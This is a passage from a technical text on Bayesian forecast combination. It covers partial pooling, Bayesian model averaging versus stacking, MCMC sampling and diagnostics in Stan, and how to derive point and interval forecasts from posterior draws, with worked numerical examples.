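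They show that estimating each unit separately adds a term h/T to the average squared error, where T is the number of periods and h depends on how noisy the data are and how far the current predictors are from their usual values. Using one common set of coefficients instead adds a term Δ, which depends on how much the units differ and does not shrink to zero as the number of units or periods grows. If the predictors are unrelated to past and future errors, the best weight on the separate forecast is Δ/(Δ + h/T). This equals 1 − B with Δ in place of τ² and h/T in place of s².

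Their partially pooled method is empirical Bayes. It estimates the centre and spread of the coefficients from the data and then treats them as known, whereas hierarchical Bayes averages over uncertainty about the centre and spread.

The first application was to quarterly house-price inflation in 362 American metropolitan areas, and the second was to monthly inflation in 187 components of the consumer price index. Both used the latest 60 observations to estimate the coefficients. The table gives each method's average squared error divided by that of the separate estimates, the share of series in which it beat the separate estimates, and the share in which it was the worst of eight methods.

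| Method | House prices: error ratio | Beat separate | Worst of eight | Consumer prices: error ratio | Beat separate | Worst of eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | 1 | – | 57% | 1 | – | 44% |
| Pooled | 0.920 | 61% | 16% | 0.878 | 44% | 40% |
| Empirical Bayes | 0.901 | 94% | 0.3% | 0.892 | 98% | 0% |
| Separate and pooled forecasts, combined with a weight for each unit | 0.921 | 94% | 0.6% | 0.897 | 97% | 0% |

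For consumer prices, pooling had the lowest average error but did worse than separate estimation in most series. Its gains came from a minority of series with large errors. Empirical Bayes had a slightly smaller average gain than pooling but almost never did worse than separate estimation.

Hierarchical Bayes did less well in simulations by Pesaran and colleagues, who report that its accuracy was highly sensitive to the choice of priors. It needs a prior for every component of the model, including the whole covariance matrix of the coefficients across units. Their empirical Bayes method avoids that choice but overstates the spread between units, because it uses the raw variance of the separate estimates, which includes their sampling error. With one coefficient, each unit's own estimate therefore gets a weight of about one half even when all the units are identical and the best weight would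 be zero.

### When pooling hurts

Full pooling can increase forecast error when the groups differ. In one set of simulations, Pesaran and colleagues used 100 units whose coefficients differed widely and predictors one standard deviation from their means. Full pooling had 5% more squared error than separate estimation at 20 periods and 57% more at 100 periods, while empirical Bayes had 12% less at 20 periods and about the same at 100. When the units differed only in their intercepts, full pooling at 20 periods had 26% less error than separate estimation and empirical Bayes had 20% less.

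Partial pooling can also make an unusual group's weight less accurate. The shrinkage formula improves a group's weight on average only if the squared distance between its true weight and the centre is less than s² + 2τ². With twelve periods and τ = 0.2, the distance must be less than 0.40. If the weights really are normal around the centre, about one group in 23 lies further away, and its loss of accuracy can be large if it is completely unlike the rest. Nugteren and colleagues advise a larger hyperprior variance when related series may differ a lot. Thompson and colleagues let the forecaster sort the variables and horizons into sets that share information only among themselves. A Student-t distribution for the group weights can also help, since it shrinks extreme groups less than a normal distribution does.

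With too few groups, the data cannot show how much the groups differ. Suppose the true τ is 0.2 and each group has twelve periods. The separate estimates have a variance of 0.083 from sampling error and 0.04 from real differences. The natural estimate of τ² is the observed variance minus 0.083, or zero if that is negative. With five groups, this estimate is zero about 39% of the time, which would lead the forecaster to give every group the same weights. With twenty groups, it is zero about 15% of the time. It would take nearly eighty groups for the observed variance to typically be two standard errors above 0.083. A hierarchical model doesn't have to set τ to zero, but with five groups its results depend heavily on the prior for τ, so the forecaster should try several priors.

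The effective number of groups may also be smaller than the actual number, because regions that go through the same recession have related errors. Pesaran and colleagues note that pooled and Bayesian forecasts are optimal only if the units are independent or nearly so.

### Weights for density forecasts

So far the weights have multiplied numbers, but they can also multiply densities. If each of K models supplies a density p_k(y), their linear pool is Σ_k w_k p_k(y), where the weights are nonnegative and sum to one. The pool tends to be too wide even if every density in it is well calibrated, which affects the coverage of its intervals. There are two standard ways to choose the weights.

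Bayesian model averaging (BMA) uses the posterior probability that each model is the true one:

w_k = P(M_k) p(D | M_k) / Σ_l P(M_l) p(D | M_l), where p(D | M_k) = ∫ p(D | θ_k, M_k) p(θ_k | M_k) dθ_k

P(M_k) is the prior probability of model k, and p(D | M_k) is its marginal likelihood, the probability density of the data averaged over the prior on the model's parameters. The marginal likelihood is also the product of the model's predictive densities for each outcome given the earlier data, so differences in log score between two models add up over time in their log odds. If two models start with equal probabilities and model 1's log score is better by an average of 0.05 per period, the odds in its favor after 100 periods are e⁵, or about 148 to 1, and its weight is 0.993. After 200 periods the odds are about 22,000 to 1. BMA therefore tends to put nearly all the weight on one model, even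 if the difference in accuracy is small. This is correct if one of the models is true, but usually none of them is.

Stacking chooses the weights that would have given the pool the best log score on data the models had not used. Yao, Pirš and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian Hierarchical Stacking*, write it as choosing w on the simplex to maximize

Σ_i log( Σ_k w_k p_{k,−i} )

Here p_{k,−i} is the density that model k assigns to outcome i when fitted to all the other data. The sum over models is inside the logarithm, so stacking scores the mixture rather than each model separately. A model that predicts poorly overall can therefore keep its weight if it assigns reasonable density to outcomes that have almost none under the other models.

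An appendix to the preprint *Bayesian hierarchical stacking* (Yao, Pirš and colleagues, 2021) works through an extreme case. The outcome is uniform between −3 and 1. Model 1 puts 99% of its probability evenly on the range from −4 to 0 and 1% on the range from 0 to 2. Model 2 puts 99% on the range from 0 to 2 and 1% on the range from −4 to 0. Model 1 gives the higher density to three quarters of all outcomes, and its stacking weight is 0.755. But its log score is better than model 2's by about 2.3 per observation on average, so BMA gives it a weight of 0.99 after two typical observations. With many observations, the average log score of the BMA forecast approaches model 1's score of 2.37 (lower is better), while the stacked mixture scores 1.78.

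Stacking can also put all its weight on one model. When Yao and colleagues made the two models more alike by raising the 1% to a third or more, model 2 added nothing useful to the mixture and its stacking weight fell to zero. BMA instead gave model 2 more weight as the models became more alike.

### Bayesian hierarchical stacking

Ordinary stacking uses the same weights everywhere, even if one model is better for some kinds of case and another for others. Yao and colleagues let the weights depend on an input x. In the simplest version x takes J values, such as the American states, and each value forms a cell. To keep the weights on the simplex, the model gives each cell j and model k an unrestricted number α_jk and sets

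w_jk = exp(α_jk) / Σ_l exp(α_jl), with α_jK = 0

With two models, α = 0 gives equal weights and α = 1 gives the first model a weight of 0.73. The prior and hyperprior are

α_jk ~ normal(μ_k, τ_k²), μ_k ~ normal, τ_k ~ half-normal

and the log posterior, apart from a constant, is

Σ_i log( Σ_k w_k(x_i) p_{k,−i} ) + Σ_k Σ_j log p(α_jk | μ_k, τ_k) + Σ_k log p(μ_k, τ_k)

The prior terms cover the first K − 1 models. The first term is the stacking objective, used here as a log likelihood. It uses p_{k,−i} because a density from a model fitted to all the data would use each observation twice, to fit the model and to evaluate it. For time series, Yao and colleagues replace p_{k,−i} with the model's predictive density for the outcome given only earlier data. They also describe versions in which the weights change over time.

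If τ_k is fixed, the posterior mode gives ordinary stacking with one set of weights when τ_k is near zero, and separate stacking in each cell when τ_k is very large. If τ_k is unknown, the mode is always complete pooling, whatever the data, because the prior density rises without limit as τ_k approaches zero when every α_jk equals μ_k. Yao and colleagues therefore sample from the posterior with MCMC and average the sampled weights. Because the pool is linear in the weights, using these averages gives the same forecast density as averaging the pools from all the draws.

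The shrinkage formula also applies approximately on the scale of α. A cell's estimate is a precision-weighted average of μ_k and the value that best fits the cell's own data. The estimate's distance from that best-fitting value shrinks in proportion to one over the cell's number of observations.

The first experiment used a survey of 3,020 households in Bangladesh with arsenic in their wells to predict whether each household was willing to switch to a neighbour's well. Five logistic regressions used arsenic, distance to a safe well, education and community membership in different forms, and the stacking weights could vary with all four. Over 50 random splits into 2,000 households for fitting and 1,020 for testing, hierarchical stacking had a better average log score and a smaller calibration error than ordinary stacking, separate stacking without a prior, and the single best model. It also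 had the best score on the households that each method predicted worst. Without the prior, almost all the weights were near 0 or 1, and those for the 7% of respondents with at least a high-school education mostly reflected chance. With training sets of 100 to 1,200 households, hierarchical stacking was still the best on every measure, and separate stacking did especially badly with small sets.

A second experiment, on simulated data, tested whether varying weights still help when the models are already very flexible. Stacking two approximations of the same curve-fitting model was about as accurate on average as the exact Bayesian calculation, and more accurate for inputs far from most of the data.

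The third experiment forecast state polls for the 2016 American presidential election one week ahead, using eight models and weights that varied by state. Because polling conditions change, Yao and colleagues used only the last four weeks to estimate the weights. Hierarchical stacking had the best average log score, followed by ordinary stacking, separate stacking by state, and the single best model. Its lead was largest in the spring, when there were few polls, and shrank as polls accumulated and the models' forecasts became more alike. Ordinary stacking did about as well as hierarchical stacking in states with few polls, but worse in states with more. Separate stacking did well only where polls were plentiful, as in Florida and North Carolina close to the election. Polls in different states tend to move together, so a test on one election provides much less evidence than fifty independent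 tests would.

Varying weights also make overfitting easier. If the weights depend on many inputs, the best fit without a prior puts all the weight for each observation on whichever model happened to do best on it. Yao and colleagues recommend letting the weights depend on only a few inputs, without interactions. They standardize the inputs and set the scales of both hyperpriors to 1. When the number of inputs or cells, M, is large, they suggest reducing the scale for τ_k in proportion to 1/√M.

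## Drawing samples from the posterior

Diebold and Pauly's normal-gamma prior has a closed-form posterior, because multiplying it by a normal likelihood gives another normal-gamma distribution. Few of the other models have a closed-form posterior, because the constant that makes the density integrate to one has no general formula. If the weights must lie on the simplex, computing that constant requires integrating a normal density over a bounded region in many dimensions. If τ has its own prior, the integral also runs over τ.

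Summing the density over a grid works for one or two unknowns. But ten simplex weights, an intercept and an error variance make eleven free unknowns, and 100 grid points for each would require 10²² evaluations. Simulation avoids the grid, and the variance of the average of S independent draws is the posterior variance divided by S, however many unknowns there are, as Fernandez-de-Retana and Almeida (2026) note in *Sampling the Funnel*, their survey of samplers for hierarchical models. Independent draws are rarely available, so MCMC uses dependent ones, but it needs only conditional distributions or ratios of densities, from which the unknown normalizing constant cancels.

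### A Gibbs sampler for free weights

A Gibbs sampler updates one block of unknowns at a time, drawing each block from its distribution given the current values of all the others. Put the intercept and the weights in one column, β = (ω_0, ω_1, …, ω_m)′, and add a column of ones to the table of past forecasts X. Let the prior on β be normal with mean b_0 and covariance matrix V_0, and let 1/σ² have a gamma distribution with shape a_0 and rate d_0, so that σ² is inverse-gamma(a_0, d_0). Unlike Diebold and Pauly's prior, this prior on the weights doesn't depend on σ², and that alone is enough to remove the closed form. The two conditional distributions are still standard:

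β | σ², y ~ normal(b_L, V_L), where V_L = (V_0⁻¹ + X′X/σ²)⁻¹ and b_L = V_L(V_0⁻¹b_0 + X′y/σ²)

σ² | β, y ~ inverse-gamma(a_0 + L/2, d_0 + ½ Σ_t (y_t − ω_0 − Σ_j ω_j x_{t,j})²)

The loop is:

1. Start from any positive value of σ², such as the least-squares estimate.
2. Draw β from its normal distribution, using the current σ².
3. Draw σ² from its inverse-gamma distribution, using the new β.
4. Store the pair and return to step 2.

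The early draws depend on the starting value, so the forecaster discards them as warm-up, also called burn-in, and keeps the next S.

In the example with forecasters A and B, the squared gaps summed to 3, the least-squares estimate of w was 0.8, and the prior on w had mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.2. Suppose now that σ² is unknown, with an inverse-gamma(2, 0.25) prior, and that the sum of squared errors at w = 0.8 is 2.75. Starting from σ² = 0.25, step 2 draws w from the earlier posterior, which has mean 0.597 and standard deviation 0.164. If the draw is 0.70, the sum of squared errors at that value is 2.75 + 3 × 0.1² = 2.78, so step 3 draws σ² from an inverse-gamma(8, 1.64) distribution. If this draw is 0.30, the precision of the data falls from 12 to 10, and the next w comes from a normal distribution with mean 0.586 and standard deviation 0.169.

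Under a hierarchical prior with ω_j ~ normal(1/m, τ²) and τ² ~ inverse-gamma(a, d), the loop also draws τ² from an inverse-gamma(a + m/2, d + ½Σ_j(ω_j − 1/m)²). The sampler can be slow to explore the posterior, because the current weights limit how far τ can move and the current τ limits how far the weights can move. When there are many groups, Fernandez-de-Retana and Almeida estimate that crossing the posterior of τ takes around 1/(1 − B)² iterations, where B is the shrinkage factor, or as many iterations as there are groups if that is fewer. With τ = 0.2, this means about 10 iterations if each group has twelve periods and about 50 if each has four.

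### Simplex weights: Metropolis steps or a change of variables

Under a Dirichlet prior, the distribution of the weights given σ² generally cannot be sampled directly. A Metropolis step instead proposes a small random change to the current weights and accepts it with probability min(1, r), where r is the posterior density at the proposed point divided by the density at the current one. After a rejection, the chain stays where it is and records the current value again. In the example with σ = 0.5 and a flat prior on w between 0 and 1, suppose the chain is at 0.7. A proposal of 0.4 has r = e^(−0.9) = 0.41, so the step accepts it 41% of the time. A proposal of 1.1 has zero posterior density, so the step always rejects it.

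The other approach is to change to coordinates that have no edges. According to Stan's *Constraint Transforms*, a manual page for a widely used Bayesian program, the program has done this since version 2.37 with the formula from hierarchical stacking, applied to numbers z_j that sum to zero:

ω_j = exp(z_j) / Σ_l exp(z_l)

The transformation stretches some regions and compresses others, so the density of z must include the factor by which volumes change, the Jacobian determinant. Here it is the product of the weights, apart from a constant:

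p(z) ∝ p(ω) · Π ω_j

A Dirichlet density, proportional to Π ω_j^(α_j − 1), becomes proportional to Π ω_j^(α_j) on the unconstrained scale. Omitting the Jacobian is therefore equivalent to lowering every α_j by one. A prior with every α_j = 2 would become the flat prior, and the flat prior would become one with infinite mass along the edges of the simplex, so the posterior might not exist. Stan samples the error's standard deviation σ as log σ, and the Jacobian is σ.

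### Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and the No-U-Turn sampler

Random proposals work poorly in many dimensions because most directions lead away from the region that holds most of the posterior probability. In an idealized comparison that Fernandez-de-Retana and Almeida report, the step size of a random-walk Metropolis sampler must shrink in proportion to D^(−1/2) as the number of unknowns D grows, and its optimal acceptance rate is about 23%. For Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), the step size shrinks only as D^(−1/4), and the optimal rate is about 65%.

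HMC treats the unknowns θ as the position of a particle and U(θ), the negative log posterior density, as its height on a landscape. Each iteration gives the particle a random momentum p and follows its motion in small steps of length ε. With a mass of one, each step has three parts:

p ← p − (ε/2)∇U(θ), then θ ← θ + εp, then p ← p − (ε/2)∇U(θ)

The gradient ∇U turns the particle back towards high posterior density. Exact motion would keep the total energy, H = U(θ) + ½p′p, constant. Finite steps introduce a small error ΔH, and HMC corrects for it by accepting the end point with probability min(1, e^(−ΔH)).

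In the example with known σ, the posterior of w has mean 0.597 and precision 37, so U(w) = 18.5(w − 0.597)². From w = 0.5 and p = 3, one step with ε = 0.1 first raises the momentum to 3.18, then moves w to 0.818, and then lowers the momentum to 2.77. The move crosses the posterior's peak and is longer than its standard deviation, but the energy rises only from 4.675 to 4.742, so the acceptance probability is e^(−0.067), or about 0.935.

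In Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, too few steps leave successive draws close together, and too many bring the particle back to where it started. The No-U-Turn sampler (NUTS) extends the path by repeated doubling until it begins to turn back on itself, so the user doesn't have to choose the number of steps.

### What JAGS and Stan do with a written model

General programs do all this from a description of the model. In Stan, the combination model with normal errors and a flat Dirichlet prior is:

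```
data {
  int<lower=1> L;
  int<lower=2> m;
  matrix[L, m] x;
  vector[L] y;
}
parameters {
  real w0;
  simplex[m] w;
  real<lower=0> sigma;
}
model {
  w ~ dirichlet(rep_vector(1, m));
  w0 ~ normal(0, 1);
  sigma ~ normal(0, 1);
  y ~ normal(w0 + x * w, sigma);
}
```

The prior scales are meant for standardized data. Stan translates the program into C++, transforms the constrained parameters, adds the Jacobians, computes the gradient automatically and runs NUTS. It tunes the step size and the particle's mass during warm-up. JAGS (Just Another Gibbs Sampler) takes a similar model description but samples the unknowns in turn, drawing directly from conditional distributions where they are standard and using Metropolis-type steps elsewhere.

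van Eijk and Ghosh (2025), in *Bayesian Modal Regression for Forecast Combinations*, chose Stan for a model with Dirichlet weights because it accepts any error distribution whose log density the user can write down. They ran two chains with 5,000 warm-up and 10,000 retained draws each, for S = 20,000. With four forecasters and 100 periods, a fit took between 3.7 and 7.6 seconds. At that speed, refitting the model for 20 series in each of 24 periods would take between half an hour and an hour.

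### Ridges, funnels and edges

**Near-identical forecasters** produce a long, narrow ridge in the posterior. When A and B had free weights, the data determined the sum of the weights 400 times as precisely as half their difference. With flat priors, the posterior in the plane of ω_A and ω_B is 40 times as long as it is wide, and the correlation between the weights is −0.999. A Gibbs sampler that updates one weight at a time can only move in short steps parallel to the axes, so it needs about 800 iterations for each effectively independent draw. The sampler with two conditional distributions above avoids this problem by drawing all the weights together. In HMC, the width of the ridge limits the step size, so a path along the ridge takes many steps unless the program adapts the particle's mass to the correlation. Rewriting the model in terms of the sum and difference of the weights helps any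 sampler, and so does merging near-copies into one forecaster.

**Few groups, or groups with little data,** produce a funnel. Under the prior w_g ~ normal(μ, τ²), the group weights scatter by about 0.2 when τ = 0.2 and by about 0.01 when τ = 0.01. A step size that suits the wide part of this posterior is some twenty times too long for the narrow part. Chains may then never enter the narrow part, and they will overstate the differences between groups and pool too little. The usual cure is to sample standardized deviations instead:

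η_g ~ normal(0, 1), w_g = μ + τη_g

This non-centred form gives w_g the same distribution, but the prior spread of η_g does not depend on τ. In Stan, declaring w_g with offset μ and multiplier τ makes the change automatically.

The centred form is better when a group has plenty of data. The likelihood then constrains w_g tightly, so η_g = (w_g − μ)/τ must change whenever τ does, and the funnel reappears in the non-centred coordinates. *Hamiltonian Monte Carlo for Hierarchical Models* (2013) reports an experiment with a ten-dimensional normal model in which the non-centred form became the more efficient one as the data became noisier. In the earlier example of three regions, the non-centred form suits the new region with four periods (B = 0.86), and the centred form suits the old region with 100 periods (B = 0.20). Papaspiliopoulos, Roberts and Sköld (2007), in *A General Framework for the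 Parametrization of Hierarchical Models*, describe intermediate forms that make convergence less sensitive to the data.

When the errors are normal with known variance, the group weights can also be integrated out. Each group's estimate ŵ_g is then normal with mean μ and variance s_g² + τ², so the sampler only has to draw μ and τ. The group weights are computed afterwards from the shrinkage formula.

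Sampling is difficult near the edge of the simplex, when the prior or the data push weights towards zero. If five of ten weights are almost zero, a symmetric random proposal keeps all five positive only about one time in 32, so a Metropolis chain hardly moves. The change of variables removes the boundary but leaves a long tail. When ω_j is close to zero, the prior density of log ω_j falls off as ω_j^(α_j), so with α_j = 0.1 it falls by a factor of e only over a distance of ten on the log scale. A chain can spend a long time moving between weights such as e^(−10) and e^(−30), which give practically the same forecast. If every α_j is below one, the posterior may also have separate peaks in different corners, and each chain may find only one.

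The choice of transformation matters here too. Until version 2.37, Stan used stick-breaking, which sets the weights one after another as shares of what remains. *Log-Simplex Constraints*, a thread on the Stan forum, explains that this constrained the last weights because the earlier ones were already fixed. Setting every α_j to at least one avoids most of these problems, but it doesn't suit a forecaster who believes that only a few forecasts deserve any weight.

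### Checking the chains

The main check is to run several chains from different starting points and compare them. For each unknown, let W be the average variance within the chains, V the variance of the chain means and N the number of draws per chain. Then

R-hat = √[(N − 1)/N + V/W]

R-hat is close to 1 when the chains agree. If four long chains for w each have a standard deviation of 0.164 and their means are 0.55, 0.60, 0.60 and 0.65, R-hat is about 1.03. These chains would pass the traditional limit of 1.1, but in *Rank-normalization, folding, and localization*, Vehtari, Gelman and colleagues (2019) recommend running at least four chains and using the draws only if R-hat is below 1.01. They also split each chain in half, to catch chains that are still drifting, and replace the draws with their ranks. In their simulations, the older version failed to detect that one of four chains had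 only a third of the variance of the others. They fix this by also computing R-hat on the draws' distances from the median.

The effective sample size (ESS) is the number of independent draws that would estimate a quantity equally well:

ESS = S / (1 + 2Σ_k ρ_k)

where ρ_k is the correlation between draws k iterations apart. If ρ_k = 0.9^k, the denominator is 19, and 4,000 draws are worth about 210. Vehtari and colleagues ask for an ESS above 400 in total, or 50 for each half of four chains, because R-hat and the ESS are themselves unreliable with fewer. They distinguish the bulk-ESS, for the centre of the distribution, from the tail-ESS, which is the smaller of the values for the 5% and 95% quantiles.

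A divergent transition is an HMC path whose energy error exceeds a set limit, which means the posterior curves too sharply there for the step size. There should be none, since divergences often mark a region that the chains are missing. In a hierarchical model, plotting them against τ usually shows them clustered at small values. A smaller step size may remove them, but the non-centred form is the better remedy if the cause is a funnel. Fernandez-de-Retana and Almeida add the E-BFMI diagnostic, which measures whether the random momenta move the chain between energy levels fast enough. Values below 0.3 suggest that they do not.

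These checks can all pass even when every chain has missed the same region or the program samples correctly from the wrong model. Simulation-based calibration tests the code. The analyst draws weights from the prior, simulates data from them, fits the model and records the rank of the true weight among the posterior draws. If the code is correct, the ranks should be uniform over many repetitions. *Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation* (2022) tests whether the method catches mistakes by including simplex transformations with deliberately faulty derivations.

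### How many draws a quantile needs

Interval forecasts depend on tail quantiles, which need more draws than means do. The Monte Carlo standard error of a mean is the posterior standard deviation divided by √ESS. For the quantile at probability p, it is √[p(1 − p)/ESS] divided by the density at the quantile. For a normal distribution, this gives the following errors, in units of the posterior standard deviation:

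| Quantity | Error with ESS 400 | Error with ESS 4,000 | ESS needed for an error of 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.050 | 0.016 | 2,500 |
| 5% or 95% quantile | 0.106 | 0.033 | 11,200 |
| 2.5% or 97.5% quantile | 0.134 | 0.042 | 17,800 |

With an effective sample size (ESS) of 400, the estimated 5% quantile could easily fall anywhere between the true 3.5% and 7% quantiles. With an ESS of 4,000, that range narrows to about 4.5% to 5.6%. Halving the Monte Carlo error takes four times as many draws. Vehtari (2020, *How many iterations to run and how many digits to report*) fitted a regression with Stan's default of 4,000 retained draws. The error of the 5% quantile was 2.3 times that of the mean, partly because its ESS was lower (2,843 against 3,945).

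How much these errors matter depends on the decision. In *For how many iterations should we run Markov chain Monte Carlo*, Margossian and Gelman (2023) estimated the recovery time from influenza five times with 4,000 draws and five times with 40. The upper end of the 90% interval ranged from 2.11 to 2.12 days in the long runs and from 2.04 to 2.25 in the short ones. They considered 40 draws good enough for medical staff. But R-hat ranged from 0.95 to 1.22 in the short runs, so confirming that 40 draws were enough would have required longer chains.

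### Cheaper substitutes

Closed-form posteriors require very little computation. With a normal-gamma prior, the forecaster computes one matrix inverse and can handle a single unknown such as τ by repeating the calculation over a grid of values. This approach is less flexible, because it requires normal errors and does not confine the weights to the simplex.

A variational approximation replaces sampling with optimization, finding the member of a simple family of distributions, often independent normals for each unknown, that is closest to the posterior. This is fast for large models, but independent normals cannot represent a ridge. For the two near-identical forecasters above, the closest member gives each weight a standard deviation of 0.014 instead of the true 0.289. The combined forecast would then include almost no uncertainty about the weights, even in a period when A and B disagree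 sharply. Margossian and Gelman mention a genomic study in which a variational approximation was less accurate than MCMC and changed the conclusions.

When a new outcome arrives, particle filters update a set of existing draws, called particles, instead of sampling again from scratch. They multiply each particle's importance by the likelihood of the new outcome and occasionally resample in proportion to importance. With importances v_i, the effective number of particles is (Σv_i)²/Σv_i². In the example with one weight and known σ, 1,000 draws from the prior still give an effective number of about 790 after all twelve periods. With ten forecasters, nine weights are free because the weights must sum to one, and if each free weight reduced the effective number by the same proportion, only about 120 would remain. Resampling removes particles with little importance and copies the others, so for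 constant weights the number of distinct values keeps falling. This is less of a problem for weights that change over time, because their random movement in each period creates new values.

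## From posterior draws to point and interval forecasts

A sampler leaves the forecaster with S draws of the intercept, the weights and the error variance. Once the new forecasts x_{L+1,1}, …, x_{L+1,m} arrive, each draw yields one simulated outcome. For s = 1, …, S:

1. Take ω_0^(s), ω_1^(s), …, ω_m^(s) and σ^(s) from the same iteration, because the posterior may link them.
2. Compute the combined mean f^(s) = ω_0^(s) + Σ ω_j^(s) x_{L+1,j}.
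3. Draw an outcome y^(s) from the model's error distribution around f^(s). For normal errors this is normal(f^(s), (σ^(s))²).

The S values y^(s) are draws from the posterior predictive distribution. Step 1 samples the unknowns from p(θ | D) and step 3 samples the outcome from p(y_{L+1} | θ), so keeping only the outcomes integrates out θ. Van Eijk and Ghosh use the average of the y^(s) as the point forecast and their empirical quantiles as the endpoints of the interval forecast.

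Suppose forecasters A and B from the example issue new forecasts of 2.0 and 3.0. The Gibbs sampler above drew w = 0.70 and σ² = 0.30. The combined mean is then 0.70 × 2.0 + 0.30 × 3.0 = 2.30, and a standard normal draw of −1.2 gives an outcome of 2.30 − 1.2 × √0.30 = 1.64. If the next pair is w = 0.55 and σ² = 0.22, the mean is 2.45, and a standard normal draw of 0.4 gives an outcome of 2.64.

With σ known to be 0.5, the posterior predictive distribution has a closed form. The combined mean is 3 − w, and the posterior of w is normal with mean 0.597 and standard deviation 0.164. The predictive distribution is therefore normal with mean 2.40 and variance 0.25 + 0.027 = 0.277. Its standard deviation is 0.526, and its 90% prediction interval runs from 1.54 to 3.27.

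A forecaster who stops after step 2 gets a much narrower range, from 2.13 to 2.67, which are the 5% and 95% quantiles of the f^(s). This range is a 90% credible interval for the combined mean. Under the model, the outcome falls in it only 39% of the time.

The plug-in interval, by contrast, keeps the error distribution but ignores uncertainty about w, which it fixes at 0.597. It runs from 1.58 to 3.23 around the same mean and, under the model, contains the outcome with probability 88% instead of 90%. That loss is small, but it would be larger if B had forecast 5.0. The plug-in interval would then run from 2.39 to 4.03, compared with 2.05 to 4.36 for the predictive interval, and would contain the outcome only 76% of the time.

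Averaging the f^(s) gives a more precise point forecast than averaging the y^(s). Both averages estimate the same mean, but the y^(s) also contain the noise from step 3. In the example, the y^(s) have a variance of 0.277 and the f^(s) a variance of 0.027, so averaging the y^(s) takes about ten times as many draws for the same accuracy. The interval must include that noise, so the forecaster can either take the 5% and 95% points of the y^(s) or average the S normal distribution functions and solve for those points.

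When σ is unknown, the predictive distribution has heavier tails than a normal distribution. In the Gibbs example, averaging over the inverse-gamma(8, d) distribution of σ² at a fixed w gives a Student-t distribution with 16 degrees of freedom. Its 99% interval extends 2.92 scale units on either side of the centre, compared with 2.58 for the normal.

### Where the width comes from

With the intercept, all the weights and σ² unknown, the two-part variance from the airline example becomes

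Var(y_{L+1} | D) = E(σ² | D) + Var(ω_0 + Σ ω_j x_{L+1,j} | D)

The first part is the expected error variance, and the second is the uncertainty about the combined mean. In the example, the second part is about a tenth of the total, but it is about half when B is 5.0.

For Dirichlet-distributed weights without an intercept, the second part has a simple formula. The covariance of ω_i and ω_j is −μ_iμ_j/(α_0 + 1), where μ_j is the mean of ω_j. Adding up these terms and the variances given earlier yields

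Var(Σ ω_j x_j) = [Σ μ_j x_j² − (Σ μ_j x_j)²] / (α_0 + 1)

The numerator is the weighted variance of the forecasts around their combined value. For the three forecasts 40, 42 and 50 and a flat Dirichlet distribution (α_0 = 3), the weighted variance is 18.7 and the variance of the combined mean is 18.7/4 = 4.7. If every α_j is 10, the variance of the combined mean falls to 18.7/31 = 0.6. When the posterior is not Dirichlet, the forecaster can compute the variance of the f^(s) directly.

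If all the forecasters agree, this part is zero, as it was for the airline in November. The interval is then as narrow as the model allows, even though forecasters who use the same data and similar methods can easily agree and all be wrong. Disagreement also affects the interval less as the record grows and α_0 increases with it. A modeler who believes that outcomes are harder to predict when forecasters disagree has to add this to the model separately, for example by letting σ² depend on the spread of the forecasts.

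Other forms of the regression keep some uncertainty when forecasters agree. An intercept adds its own variance to the predictive variance. If the weights need not sum to one and every forecaster predicts x, uncertainty about the sum of the weights adds x²·Var(Σω_j).

### One number from a distribution

Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, argues that the choice of a point forecast should be based on the loss, the penalty for forecasting x when the outcome is y. The best point forecast minimizes the expected loss under the predictive distribution. With predictive draws y^(s), the forecaster averages the loss over the draws for each candidate x and picks the x with the smallest average.

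The mean minimizes expected squared error, and the median minimizes expected absolute error. If the loss per unit of shortfall is k times the loss per unit of excess, the best point forecast is the quantile at probability k/(k + 1). With k = 9 this is the 90% quantile, which is 3.08 in the example.

Gneiting shows that an informed forecaster can score worse than an uninformed one when the score doesn't match the forecast. In his simulation, an asset's value is the square of a normal variable whose variance changes from day to day. A "statistician" knows that variance and forecasts the true mean every day, while an "optimist" always forecasts 5 and a "pessimist" always forecasts 0.05. Over 100,000 days, the statistician has the lowest mean squared error, at 5.07 against 7.61 for the pessimist and 22.73 for the optimist. But the pessimist has a slightly lower mean absolute error than the statistician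 (0.96 against 0.97), and the optimist has a lower mean relative error (0.87 against 0.97), which divides the absolute error by the forecast.

The statistician had the right distribution but reported the wrong feature of it for absolute and relative error. The median of this skewed distribution is 0.455 times its mean, and reporting the median gives a mean absolute error of 0.86. For relative error, the best forecast is 2.366 times the mean, which scores 0.75.

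The mode, the most probable value, is harder to justify. *Testing Forecast Rationality for Measures of Central Tendency* (2019) considers a loss that counts a miss whenever the outcome is more than δ from the forecast. It notes that this loss leads to the midpoint of the most probable interval of length 2δ, which approaches the mode only as δ shrinks to zero, although textbooks sometimes derive the mode from this loss. At δ = 0 the loss is useless for a continuous outcome, because every forecast misses. Estimating a mode from draws also requires smoothing, since no two draws are equal.

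In the example, the predictive distribution is normal, so its mean, median and mode are all 2.40. On a scale where the distribution is skewed, they can be far apart.

### Back from logarithms

van Eijk and Ghosh model the logarithms of revenues, which makes the errors relative, and convert the result with exp(ŷ). Suppose that 2.0 and 3.0 are the logarithms of two forecasts of 7.4 and 20.1. On the log scale the predictive distribution is still normal with mean M = 2.403 and variance V = 0.277, so the outcome itself is log-normal. The best point forecast now depends on the loss:

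| Loss | Best forecast | Formula | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | Mean | exp(M + V/2) | 12.7 |
| Absolute error | Median | exp(M) | 11.1 |
| Absolute error divided by the outcome | Median of the density reweighted by 1/y | exp(M − V) | 8.4 |
| Absolute error divided by the forecast | Median of the density reweighted by y | exp(M + V) | 14.6 |
| Shortfall nine times as costly as excess | 90% quantile | exp(M + 1.28√V) | 21.7 |

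Converting the log forecast with exp(M) therefore gives the median, as SAS's *Forecasting Process Details* explains for monotonic transformations in general. The median is a good forecast under absolute error but too low under squared error. *Identifying and Overcoming Transformation Bias in Forecasting Models* (2022) derives the shortfall from Jensen's inequality, exp(E(log y)) ≤ E(y), and warns that models trained on log sales therefore tend to under-forecast sales. The best forecast under percentage error is lower still, and for a log-normal distribution it is also the mode.

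With draws, the forecaster doesn't need these formulas and can instead exponentiate every y^(s) first and then take the mean, median or quantile of the results. V includes the uncertainty about the weight, so that uncertainty also affects the point forecast. The plug-in version has V = 0.25 and gives a mean of 12.5 instead of 12.7.

Correcting the bias isn't always worthwhile, because the correction relies on an estimated variance. Demetrescu, Golosnoy and Titova (2020), in *Bias corrections for exponentially transformed forecasts*, compared several corrections in simulations and on asset price volatility data, and found that none was best in every case.

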